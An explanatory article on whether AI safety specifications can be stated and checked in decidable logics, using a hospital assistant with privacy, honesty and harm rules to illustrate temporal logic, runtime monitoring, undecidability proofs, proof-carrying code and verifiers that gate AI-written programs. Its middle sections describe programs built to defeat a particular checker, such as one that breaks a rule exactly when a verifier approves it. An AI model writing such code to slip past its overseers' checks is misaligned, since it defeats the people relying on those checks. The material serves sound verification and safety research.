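# Can AI safety specifications be written in decidable logics?

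## What it means for a safety specification to be decidable

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every input. Engineers use such algorithms to check that a circuit or a flight controller does what it should. In AI safety, the questions are about specifications, which state precisely, in a formal language, what a system must or must not do. Nobody can prove that an AI system behaves safely without first specifying what safe behaviour is. For some formal languages, one algorithm can answer a given kind of question about every statement in the language. Other languages are so expressive that no such algorithm exists. Whether a safety rule for AI can be written in a decidable language depends on the rule and on what one asks about it.

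Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant that takes questions from staff, patients and relatives, and can open patient records, send messages and pass on instructions about care. The hospital gives it three rules in English. Under the privacy rule, the assistant may show a patient's record only to people treating that patient. Under the honesty rule, it must never lead anyone to believe something it thinks is false. Under the harm rule, it must not harm anyone. A new nurse would follow all three without asking for definitions, but a program that checks the assistant needs them written in a formal language.

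### Writing the rules in logic

Propositional logic deals in whole sentences, each true or false, and joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Let S stand for "Dr Lee sees record 17" and T for "Dr Lee treats patient 17". For this doctor and this patient the privacy rule becomes

S → T

which is false only when S is true and T is false. A program can test any propositional formula by writing out a truth table, with one row for each way of making the letters true or false. With n letters there are 2ⁿ rows, so the procedure always finishes. The drawback is that the formula covers one pair of people. A hospital with 2,000 staff and 10,000 patients would need twenty million of them.

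First-order logic adds variables that range over objects, along with the quantifiers "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). One line now covers the whole hospital:

∀x ∀y (Shows(x, y) → Treats(x, y))

A safety specification might require that, for every person x and patient y, if the assistant shows x the record of y, then x treats y. "Treats" is a primitive predicate, meaning that the language uses it without defining it, so something outside the logic, perhaps a ward roster, has to determine whether x treats y.

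Neither formula mentions time. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, adds it by treating a run of a system as an endless row of instants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry calls it the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. Its operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". The privacy rule for Dr Lee, imposed at every instant, is G (S → T). A small part of the harm rule needs "eventually" as well:

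G (Alarm → F NurseCalled)

A temporal formula can state that whenever a patient's alarm sounds, the assistant calls a nurse at that instant or later. The formula is true or false of a trace, which is the sequence of states or events in one run.

First-order temporal logic combines quantifiers with temporal operators, and it expresses the full privacy rule as G ∀x ∀y (Shows(x, y) → Treats(x, y)). Writing a rule in this logic requires choices that English leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a quantifier may range over the people who exist at the instant in question or over everyone in history, past and future. "Every human is born after 1888" is true on the narrower reading but false on the wider one. The harm rule has the same ambiguity, since "no one" may or may not include people born after the assistant acts.

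### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

Decidability is a property of questions with infinitely many possible inputs. One such question is whether a formula is true in every possible situation, where the input can be any formula of the language. For propositional logic, truth tables decide this question. It makes little sense to ask whether a question about a single formula is decidable. If the only question is whether the privacy rule is consistent, then either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which.

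In first-order logic, the question of whether a formula is true in every situation is only semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The algorithm lists all possible proofs one by one. If the formula is true in every situation, it has a proof, and the algorithm will eventually reach it. Otherwise the search never ends, and someone watching it cannot tell whether a proof is still to come. The question is undecidable because no algorithm answers it correctly for every formula. For some other undecidable questions, no algorithm can even confirm every yes.

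A problem is decidable if one algorithm can confirm every yes and another can confirm every no, because running them side by side will always produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the decidability of linear temporal logic to the finite model property, which means that any formula true in some model is also true in some finite model. One program can therefore look for a proof that a formula contradicts itself while another looks for a finite model that makes it true, and one of them will eventually succeed. First-order logic as a whole lacks the finite model property, but logicians have found many decidable fragments of it. A fragment restricts a logic's grammar without changing the meaning of the formulas that remain.

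A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which is the usual mark of a practical method. Testing propositional formulas for consistency belongs to NP, the class of questions where a program can check a proposed solution (here, one row of the truth table) in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this test. Building the truth table takes exponential time because each new letter doubles the number of rows, and 300 letters give more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

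Checking consistency becomes even harder when a logic combines quantifiers with time. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, 2022) shows that the problem is ExpSpace-complete for several decidable fragments of first-order temporal logic, so on some inputs any algorithm needs memory that grows exponentially with the formula. Capping the number of instants lowers the complexity to NExpTime, which is defined like NP but with exponential instead of polynomial time. If a hospital wrote its rules in one of these fragments, the check would be guaranteed to finish in principle, but it could need more time or memory than the hospital has.

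### Three questions about one rule

Someone who calls a specification language "decidable" may have any of three questions in mind.

A formula is satisfiable if some possible situation or system makes it true. Checking satisfiability tests whether a set of rules is consistent, preferably before a conflict arises in use. Suppose a patient's daughter, who is not treating him, asks whether he is dying, and any reply short of showing her the record will leave her believing something the assistant takes to be false. Let S mean that she sees the record and B that she ends up with the false belief. The privacy rule requires not-S, the honesty rule requires not-B, and the situation guarantees S or B. Each of the four rows of the truth table violates at least one of these conditions, so the two rules cannot both hold in that situation.

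Model checking determines whether every run of a given model of a system satisfies a formula. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) details the usual method, which turns the negation of the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that accepts exactly the traces that violate the formula. A program combines this automaton with the model of the system and searches for a run that both allow. Any such run is a counterexample, and if none exists, the model satisfies the formula. Program verification checks the code itself instead of a model. No general algorithm can do this, even for simple formulas, because Rice's theorem rules out deciding any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute.

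Monitoring checks whether a finite trace, such as the assistant's log up to this morning, satisfies a rule. It needs no model of the system and covers only what has happened.

The privacy rule can get a different answer each time. It is consistent, since an assistant that never opens a record satisfies it. A model of the actual assistant may still break it, for example on a run where a doctor leaves a patient's team while the record is open on the screen. Last month's log may contain no violations because no doctor left a team with a record open that month.

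For some logics, an algorithm exists for some of the three questions but not for others. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) shows this for a first-order temporal language designed for monitoring Android apps. Its example rule is that an app must not send text messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. The rule has the same form as the hospital's privacy rule, with "sends" for "shows" and "is a contact" for "treats". Quantifiers in the language range only over things that appear in the trace at the current instant, so the monitor checks only the numbers that received a message, not every possible number. In the comparison with propositional temporal logic below, PSpace is the class of questions that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

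| Question | Propositional temporal logic | First-order language of Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule consistent? | Decidable, PSpace-complete | Undecidable |
| Does this finite model obey it? | Decidable, PSpace-complete | Decidable, within exponential memory |
| Is it true of this trace, taken as finished? | Decidable, time proportional to rule length times trace length | Decidable, PSpace-complete |
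| Has the trace so far settled the matter for good? | Decidable, PSpace-complete | Undecidable |

The undecidability of consistency follows from an older result by Boris Trakhtenbrot, who proved that no algorithm can tell which first-order sentences have finite models. Bauer and colleagues show how to turn any first-order sentence into a temporal formula that is satisfiable exactly when the sentence has a finite model, so no algorithm can test whether these formulas are satisfiable either. The two decidable entries in the right-hand column hold only if the programs that evaluate predicates such as "is a contact" also stay within similar memory bounds. A program that checks a contact list or a ward roster easily meets this condition, but it is unclear what program would evaluate "harms".

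The last two rows are both about monitoring, and the alarm rule shows why they differ. Suppose an alarm has just sounded and the assistant has not yet called a nurse. If the log is treated as finished, the rule is broken. If the assistant calls a nurse at the next event, the rule is satisfied. Bauer and colleagues want a monitor whose verdicts are final, so it must account for every way the trace might continue. Bollig gives such a monitor three possible outputs, which are true, false and "?". In his example, a system idles for any number of steps, produces either an error or an all-clear, and then idles forever. For the rule that no error ever occurs, the monitor outputs "?" during the first idle stretch and false upon an error. It outputs true upon an all-clear because the model of the system excludes any later error.

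Without such a model, the hospital's monitor can return false for the privacy rule but never true, because a later request could always break it. The monitor can return neither true nor false for the alarm rule, because a nurse may still come, however long the delay, and another alarm may still go unanswered. Replacing "eventually" with "within five steps", a bounded form that Bollig also defines, makes a missed deadline detectable in a finite trace.

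No monitor for the first-order language can detect every case where the trace so far already determines the verdict. Bauer and colleagues therefore build one that is sound but incomplete. Its true and false verdicts are always right, but it may keep printing "?" after the trace has determined the answer. This is acceptable for the privacy rule, where a single forbidden display is enough to show a violation. An undecidable language can still contain many rules that are easy to monitor.

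### Guaranteed Safe AI and what decidability adds

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), the best-known proposal for putting formal specifications at the centre of AI safety, does not require a decidable logic. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

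The formal definition is looser than the word "guarantee" suggests. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next; the set leaves room for uncertainty that no single distribution captures. The specification ψ is a function from policies and world models to a number between 0 and 1:

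ψ(π, m) ∈ [0, 1]

For the hospital, ψ might be 1 if the privacy rule holds on every run and 0 otherwise, or it might be the probability that a year passes without an unanswered alarm. The verifier is an algorithm that "computes or estimates" this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible set. The definition doesn't mention logic, and ψ need not be exactly computable. A footnote allows a verifier that never terminates, as long as its estimates keep getting more accurate. Where the guarantee has to be strong, Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for a proof or sound bound, or at least a known limit, after a finite time, on how much of the system's behaviour remains unexamined.

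If the hospital writes its rule in a decidable logic and has a finite model of the assistant, the verifier can be a decision procedure, which reaches a verdict on every version of the assistant that the developers submit, given enough time and memory. If the question is undecidable, the verifier may never stop. When it is still running after a month, the hospital cannot tell whether the assistant is dangerous or the search needs more time. Someone may still find a proof for this particular assistant and rule. Such a proof is a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, however hard the proof was to find. A system can therefore be proved safe without a decidable logic, but there is then no guarantee that the verifier will reach a verdict.

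The answer is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof relative to the model supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ about the real world. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent. Facts missing from the hospital's records cause separate problems.

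Decidability also doesn't ensure that a rule means what its author wanted. The formula for the privacy rule is only as accurate as the roster that defines "treats". The roster may omit a doctor covering for a sick colleague, and the formula would let a nurse on the roster open the record out of curiosity. "Harm" is harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate, with cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed, and they see similar difficulties in a rule against lying. A measurable proxy could replace it, but they warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy. If the hospital defines harm as a rise in a patient's recorded pain score, a program can quickly check every log against the rule, but an assistant that discourages nurses from recording pain will pass.

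## The argument that alignment is undecidable

Several authors have used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system, however precisely people define safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, gave the version on which later papers build. It has three premises:

1. The system can run any program, because an agent of general intelligence can carry out any computation that a person with pencil and paper can.
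2. The safety rule concerns what the system does, not how its code is written.
3. A verifier must always finish, and must be right about every program.

The conclusion is that no such verifier exists. Alfonseca and colleagues assume the best case, where people have already stated the rule exactly, and they represent harm by a single explicit operation that a program either performs or does not. The conclusion therefore does not depend on the vagueness of words like "harm".

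### The halting reduction

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable. Suppose a program D always gave the correct result. Then we could number all programs and write a program G that takes a number n and uses D to check whether program n stops on input n. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G runs on its own number, it stops exactly when D outputs that it does not, so D is wrong about G.

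Now suppose the hospital has a verifier that reads the code of any program and correctly reports whether the program ever breaks the privacy rule. Take any program M and any input w, and write this new program:

*Run M on w without showing anything to anyone. If M stops, show record 17 to a stranger.*

The new program breaks the privacy rule exactly when M stops on w. A computer could mechanically paste M and w into the template, run the verifier on the new program and use the result to determine whether M stops on w. This would solve the halting problem for every M and w, which is impossible, so the verifier cannot exist. Logicians call this kind of argument a reduction because it reduces a problem known to be undecidable to the problem in question.

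Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning every property that some programs have and others lack. The proof uses two programs, exactly one of which has the property. One runs forever and does nothing, and the other is called q. A new program runs M on w and then behaves like q. If M stops, the new program behaves like q, and otherwise it behaves like the program that does nothing. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore also decide whether M stops.

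Rice's theorem has a narrower scope than Alfonseca and colleagues give it. They state that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a program) is undecidable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that having exactly n internal states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. The theorem covers only properties that depend on the relation between input and output, not running time, memory use or the text of the code. The hospital could require that the assistant's code contain no instruction for opening records. This requirement is stricter than the privacy rule, and a program can check it by reading the code. Fox also stresses that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but leaves open whether someone can determine if a particular program has the property.

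Alfonseca and colleagues partly answer that last point. Their proof uses a single fixed program that takes M and w as input, so whether a program will do harm on a given input is undecidable even for that one program. They then infer that any superintelligent system is in the same position because it can simulate every other program. This inference is doubtful, because the ability to run any program makes the safety question undecidable only when the outcome of such a run can trigger the forbidden act. Suppose the assistant can run any code that staff give it, but only in a sealed compartment with no access to records or messages. It can then carry out every possible computation without ever showing anyone a record.

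### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks how much of its job a verifier can still do if it need not always finish. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them. Every verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time, though the search for one may go on forever. Whether a rulebook covers a given program is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that every yes can be confirmed.

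A gatekeeper can confirm every violation of a rule of the form "never do X" by running the program until X happens, with the number of steps as the certificate. But it cannot confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is "never show record 17 to a stranger", a program that runs another program M and then shows the record to a stranger complies exactly when M never stops. A method that confirmed every case of compliance would therefore detect every M that never stops, and running it alongside M would decide the halting problem.

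Pérez-Acle proves that for two other rules a gatekeeper can confirm neither compliance nor violation. One is a confidentiality rule, which compares two runs and requires the program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it received. A program that publishes its secret only if M stops complies exactly when M never stops, so the gatekeeper cannot confirm compliance. Another program publishes a 0 immediately when given one secret, but only after M stops when given the other. Its two reports differ exactly when M never stops, so the gatekeeper cannot confirm a violation either. An observer who sees a 0 in one report and nothing yet in the other cannot tell whether the second 0 is late or will never appear.

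The other is the rule that the program must eventually answer every request. Suppose a program responds to request n by running M for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and answers if it has not. This program answers every request exactly when M never stops. Violations are no easier to confirm, because a program that responds to any request by running M and answering once M stops breaks the rule exactly when M never stops.

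All these cases have the same explanation. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can confirm that programs belong to a category of visible behaviour exactly when an algorithm can list a set of finite records such that the programs in the category are those whose behaviour includes at least one of the records. "Has shown record 17 to a stranger" passes this test because one line of a log settles it and nothing later can undo it. "Never shows a record to a stranger" fails because the next line may be a violation. "Answers every request" fails because a finite log covers only finitely many requests. By the same test, a gatekeeper could confirm that the assistant writes an audit entry as its first act when it starts up.

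For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and perform the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. When Pérez-Acle wrote, mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved the conjecture, and they knew of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test of feasible length. A proof of the conjecture would certify this program, but any fixed method of certification will miss other safe programs.

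Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the rulebook's checker would accept, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. A sound checker can never accept such a certificate, because the program would then find it and be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program never does anything forbidden. This safe but unapproved program is only slightly longer than the checker itself.

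### Systems that modify themselves

An AI system that rewrites its own code seems to raise a harder problem, since a safety certificate for one version may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers both fixed and self-modifying systems in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. For fixed systems, he combines Rice's theorem with results by Kurt Gödel and Boris Trakhtenbrot. For self-modifying systems, he describes the modification as a computable function Φ that takes the code of one version and returns the code of the next. He then asks whether an algorithm can decide if a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

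He assumes that two programs with the same behaviour always have successors with the same behaviour. Whether a program agrees with its successor then depends only on what the program computes. If some programs agree with their successors and others don't, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This does not follow. In his own example, "safe" means that the program gives an answer on every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always prints "unsafe" gives the correct result for all safe programs. The undecidability in his theorem can come entirely from programs whose present safety is unknown.

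A different example does support the conclusion. Suppose a program runs machine M on input w and, if M halts, shows record 17 to the patient's own doctor. Suppose an update then redirects everything the program displays to a stranger. The original program obeys the privacy rule whether or not M halts, but the updated program breaks it exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could decide whether each safe program stays safe after this update would therefore solve the halting problem.

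Gumbau Mezquita's further claim, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, is too strong. An assistant might rewrite its medical advice every night but be unable to alter a filter that checks each request for a record against the ward roster. Its behaviour may change forever, while a proof about the filter remains valid. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can take a system outside his theorem, but he counts the restriction as a loss of generality. A hospital could also stop the assistant after each update and check the new version before it runs, which takes time but does not require anyone to predict the result of the update.

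### Whether the verifier needs arithmetic

Gumbau Mezquita's use of Gödel depends on another premise, that any formal framework for judging a general system must contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, because such a system can compute with whole numbers. Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a framework is consistent and an algorithm can list its axioms, then some statements in its language can be neither proved nor refuted in it. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some systems are safe even though their safety cannot be proved in the framework. The 2026 article *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways.

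The inference is correct for programs in general. If a framework proved every true statement of the form "this program never shows a record to a stranger", and no false ones, an algorithm could confirm every compliant program by listing the framework's proofs. Pérez-Acle showed that no algorithm can confirm them all. Any sound framework therefore fails to prove some compliant programs compliant.

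The premise is much weaker when the hospital wants to judge one system, because a proof about a system need not cover everything the system can compute. Suppose every request to open a record passes through the roster filter, which refuses anyone not listed as treating the patient. A proof that the filter lets no unlisted person through has to cover only the filter's few states. The proof allows for any request, so it holds however much arithmetic the assistant does before making one. Propositional temporal logic is therefore enough to state the rule and check it.

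Gumbau Mezquita discusses filters of this kind, which engineers call shields. He objects that the system loses every option that the shield's language cannot express. This is a serious problem for the harm rule, since a shield against harm needs some way to recognise harm. The objection limits which rules a shield can enforce, but it does not show that judging a general system always requires arithmetic. Some rules do require it, such as a limit on a patient's total dose. Even then, Gödel's theorem guarantees only that some statement is unprovable, and that may not be the hospital's statement about its assistant.

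### Designing a system for verification

The most direct reply rejects the requirement that the verifier be right about every program. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose designing AI systems so that their safety can be proved, and running only those systems. Their central tool is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Hardware would check the proof and block any program without a valid one. An AI could discover the algorithm, write the code and search for the proof, while people would keep control of the specification and the proof checker.

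The halting reduction is a weak objection to this arrangement. If someone submits the program that runs M and then shows record 17 to a stranger, the hardware rejects it unless it comes with a proof that M never stops. The hardware will also reject some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle's construction guarantees that there are infinitely many of these. That matters only if the hospital needs one of them and has no substitute that can be proved safe.

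The same arrangement answers another of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments. He claims that supervising one general AI with another leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, and so just as hard to verify. A proof checker only confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines, which it can do without reproducing the system's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the Metamath proof language that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

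Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated a reply of this kind. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a superintelligent system would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. A general programming language does not by itself prevent verification. Tegmark and Omohundro point to seL4, an operating-system kernel whose makers proved its properties with enormous effort. It is written mostly in C, a language that can express any computation. Unpredictable surroundings are a greater obstacle, because a proof about them depends on a model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

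Computability theory doesn't answer the practical question of whether people can build useful AI in this way. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems they would allow to run will not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. Other AI systems would have to extract what the networks have learned and turn it into ordinary code.

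Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that there is no alternative to proof. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a capable adversary may find out how. This is correct for a fully described finite machine if a list of every state the machine can reach counts as a proof. Such a list may be far too long to write, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

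### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that no algorithm can judge arbitrary AI systems, and propose building AI that is guaranteed to stop. A feed-forward neural network does the same amount of computation each time because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is L bits long and a "judge" program can tell whether an output is acceptable for a given input, then whether the network's outputs are always acceptable is decidable, because a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs. However, a message of 125 characters at eight bits each already gives about 10³⁰¹ inputs to try.

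Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless dummy answer that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output the system returns is acceptable, but someone must still write the judge, which is the hardest part for the honesty and harm rules.

Loops can remove the guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates a marker that ends the text, and nothing ensures that it will generate one. Developers impose a maximum length, but an agent may call the model repeatedly in a larger loop that has no limit. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter, or some equivalent mechanism, that forces the whole system into a final state. They acknowledge that although this makes safety decidable, the system may still be unsafe and the check may not be practical to run.

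A property can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. Pérez-Acle describes a program that, given a number n, runs another program M for n steps, then prints 1 if M has halted or 0 if it has not. This program halts on every input, but it always prints 0 exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it always prints 0. The proposal of Melo and colleagues therefore needs a limit on input size as well as a guarantee of halting. Their network has such a limit, but an assistant that accepts conversations of any length does not.

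### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the finite reply

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finiteness of real computers does not avoid undecidability, because of Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950. The theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, where a structure is a collection of objects with relations between them.

The proof describes the computation of any program M in a single sentence, which states that time and memory form a grid, that the first row contains M's starting position, that each later row follows from the one before by M's instructions, and that some row contains a stopping state. A finite structure satisfying this sentence exists exactly when M stops. An algorithm can find such a structure, if there is one, by trying larger and larger structures. But confirming that none exists would confirm that M never stops, and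 no algorithm can do this for every program that never stops. Since a sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when its negation is true in none, no algorithm can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures.

For first-order sentences, truth in all finite structures is thus harder to check than truth in all structures, which is at least semi-decidable. A company that sells the hospital's assistant around the world wants one guarantee for hospitals of every size, each with finitely many patients and staff. If its specifications can be any first-order sentences, no algorithm can always determine whether such a guarantee holds.

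Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search decides safety for any fixed finite structure, but replies that self-modification may produce a different structure next. If the machine's memory has a fixed limit that updates cannot raise, however, every later version fits within that limit, so the number of possible versions is finite. The theorem applies only when size has no upper bound. It also concerns first-order logic as a whole, and in many fragments an algorithm can decide whether a sentence has a finite model. A company that keeps to one of these fragments can check its rules for hospitals of every size at once.

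### The cost of a time limit

The only remaining objection to finite systems is the time it takes to check them. Suppose the hospital stops every program after T steps and asks only whether it breaks the privacy rule before then. This is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

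The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what a checker predicts. Given a checker and a limit of T steps, the program obtains a copy of its own code and runs the checker on it with that limit. If the verdict is "safe", the program shows record 17 to a stranger. If the verdict is "unsafe", the program stops without showing anything. A checker that finishes well within T steps leaves the program time to act, so its verdict is wrong either way. To be right about this program, the checker must use nearly all the available time.

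A checker that takes fewer than T/c steps on every program must give a wrong answer, or none, on at least one of them. The constant c reflects the extra work of running one program inside another. The program on which the checker fails is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of T.

The same result shows that the finiteness of computers helps little. A program with m bits of memory, including those that record its place in the code, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without outside input or breaking the rule, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever and never break the rule. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the program ever breaks the rule by checking its first 2ᵐ steps. But a checker that is always right must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some program, and it needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. Even for 300 bits,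 which is less than 40 bytes, no computer could finish that many steps.

This bound applies only to the worst case, and does not limit average running time or checkers that may decline to answer. Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that random programs are seldom hard to check. The hard programs are ones that somebody has written to defeat a particular checker. A hospital that runs code from an AI it distrusts cannot rule out such programs, but it can refuse any program that its checker fails to approve in time.

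None of these results depends on a complicated rule. If V stands for "the assistant shows a record to a stranger", the rule in the halting reduction is G ¬V. This is one of the simplest formulas of propositional temporal logic, a logic in which consistency and checking finite models are both decidable. The undecidability comes from allowing any program as the verifier's input, so choosing a weaker logic for the rule cannot remove it. For the same reason, the theorems do not show that any particular safety rule is impossible to write in a decidable logic. Whether a rule can be written in one depends on what it has to express, including words such as "everyone" and "someone".

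## Quantification: rules about everyone and someone

The privacy rule covers everyone in the hospital, so stating it in one line requires quantifiers. First-order logic has them, but as a whole it is undecidable. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for an algorithm that determines whether a first-order formula is true in every situation. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Turing showed how to construct, for any machine, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. An algorithm for provability could therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, which he had already proved no algorithm can do.

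The result concerns every possible hospital. A program can check a first-order rule against one finite staff list by going through everyone on it. The difficulty arises in deciding whether the hospital's rules are consistent, or whether one follows from the others, whoever works there. Both are questions of satisfiability, because a rule follows from others exactly when no situation makes the others true and the rule false.

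Any first-order sentence can be rewritten with its quantifiers at the front, and their order strongly affects whether a class of such sentences is decidable. Kurt Gödel and others found a decision algorithm for sentences with the prefix ∀∀∃ and no function symbols or equals sign. Swapping the last two quantifiers gives the class ∀∃∀, which Kahr, Moore and Wang proved undecidable in 1962.

### Sentences with small models

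Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel published one of the first decidable classes in 1928. In the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, every "there is" comes before every "for every", and there are no function symbols. Here is an example:

∃p ∀x ∀y (Treats(lee, p) ∧ ¬Shows(lee, p) ∧ (Shows(x, y) → Treats(x, y)))

The sentence is true if Dr Lee treats some patient p whose record she does not see, and the privacy rule holds. If this is so in a hospital of 12,000 people, we can delete everyone except Dr Lee and one such patient. The facts about these two do not change, and a statement about every pair of people remains true when there are fewer pairs. The sentence therefore has a model with two objects.

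The same argument works for the whole class. From any model of a sentence, we can keep the objects that the constants name and one object for each existential variable, and delete the rest. So a satisfiable sentence has a model with at most as many objects as the sentence has constants and existential variables combined, or with one object if it has neither. The example has one constant and one existential variable, so the limit is two objects. Two objects form four ordered pairs, and "treats" and "shows" can each be true or false of each pair, which makes 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If none of them makes the sentence true, and no model with one object does either, the sentence is unsatisfiable.

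The hospital can use this to check whether its access rules guarantee privacy. Suppose it has three:

1. ∀x ∀y (Shows(x, y) → Listed(x, y) ∨ OnCall(x, y))
2. ∀x ∀y (Listed(x, y) → Treats(x, y))
3. ∀x ∀y (OnCall(x, y) → Treats(x, y))

The assistant shows a record only to people on the patient's list or on call for the patient (rule 1). People on the list treat the patient (rule 2), and so do people on call (rule 3). The privacy rule says that the assistant shows a record only to people who treat the patient. It follows from the access rules if they have no model together with its negation, ∃x ∃y (Shows(x, y) ∧ ¬Treats(x, y)). If such a model existed, it would contain people a and b such that the assistant shows b's record to a, but a does not treat b. By rule 1, a is on b's list or on call for b, so a treats b by rule 2 or rule 3, which is a contradiction. The access rules therefore entail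 the privacy rule for hospitals of every size. Without rule 3, there would be a counterexample with two people, in which the assistant shows b's record to a, who is on call for b but does not treat b.

The check negates the conclusion, so the conclusion's quantifiers may come in the opposite order from those in the assumptions. "For every disclosure there is a log entry" is acceptable as a rule to prove, because its negation begins with "there is", but the same sentence falls outside the class when used as an assumption.

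The check can take a long time even though the models are small. A predicate with k places has dᵏ possible facts over d objects, and k can grow with the length of the formula. The resulting propositional problem may be exponentially longer than the original, and satisfiability for the class is NExpTime-complete. *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (Chew, Janota and colleagues, 2026) lists subclasses with lower complexity. For Horn rules, which draw at most one positive conclusion from their conditions, satisfiability can be decided in exponential time. Rules 2 and 3 are Horn rules, but rule 1 is not, because it ends in an "or". If no rule has more than three variables, d objects give at most d³ cases per rule, and the test is in NP.

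### The supervisor rule

Now add the rule that every clinician has a supervisor who is a clinician:

∀x (Clinician(x) → ∃y (Clinician(y) ∧ Supervises(y, x)))

The deletion argument fails here because "there is" now comes after "for every". If we keep only Dr Lee, we lose her supervisor. If we put the supervisor back, that person needs a supervisor too, and so does each person we add after that.

The rule alone still has a tiny model, in which Dr Lee supervises herself. If the hospital also forbids people to supervise themselves and forbids any two people to supervise each other, the smallest model that includes Dr Lee has three clinicians, supervising one another in a circle. Counting one constant and one existential variable would have given a limit of two. If a supervisor's supervisor also counts as one's supervisor, any circle would make someone their own supervisor, so only an endless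 chain of clinicians can satisfy the rules. A program that allows infinite models would report that the rules are consistent, although no actual hospital could obey them.

Rules like these are why first-order logic as a whole lacks the finite model property. *The Triguarded Fragment* (Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus, 2026) gives a geographical example in which, whenever one place is south of another, some place lies between them.

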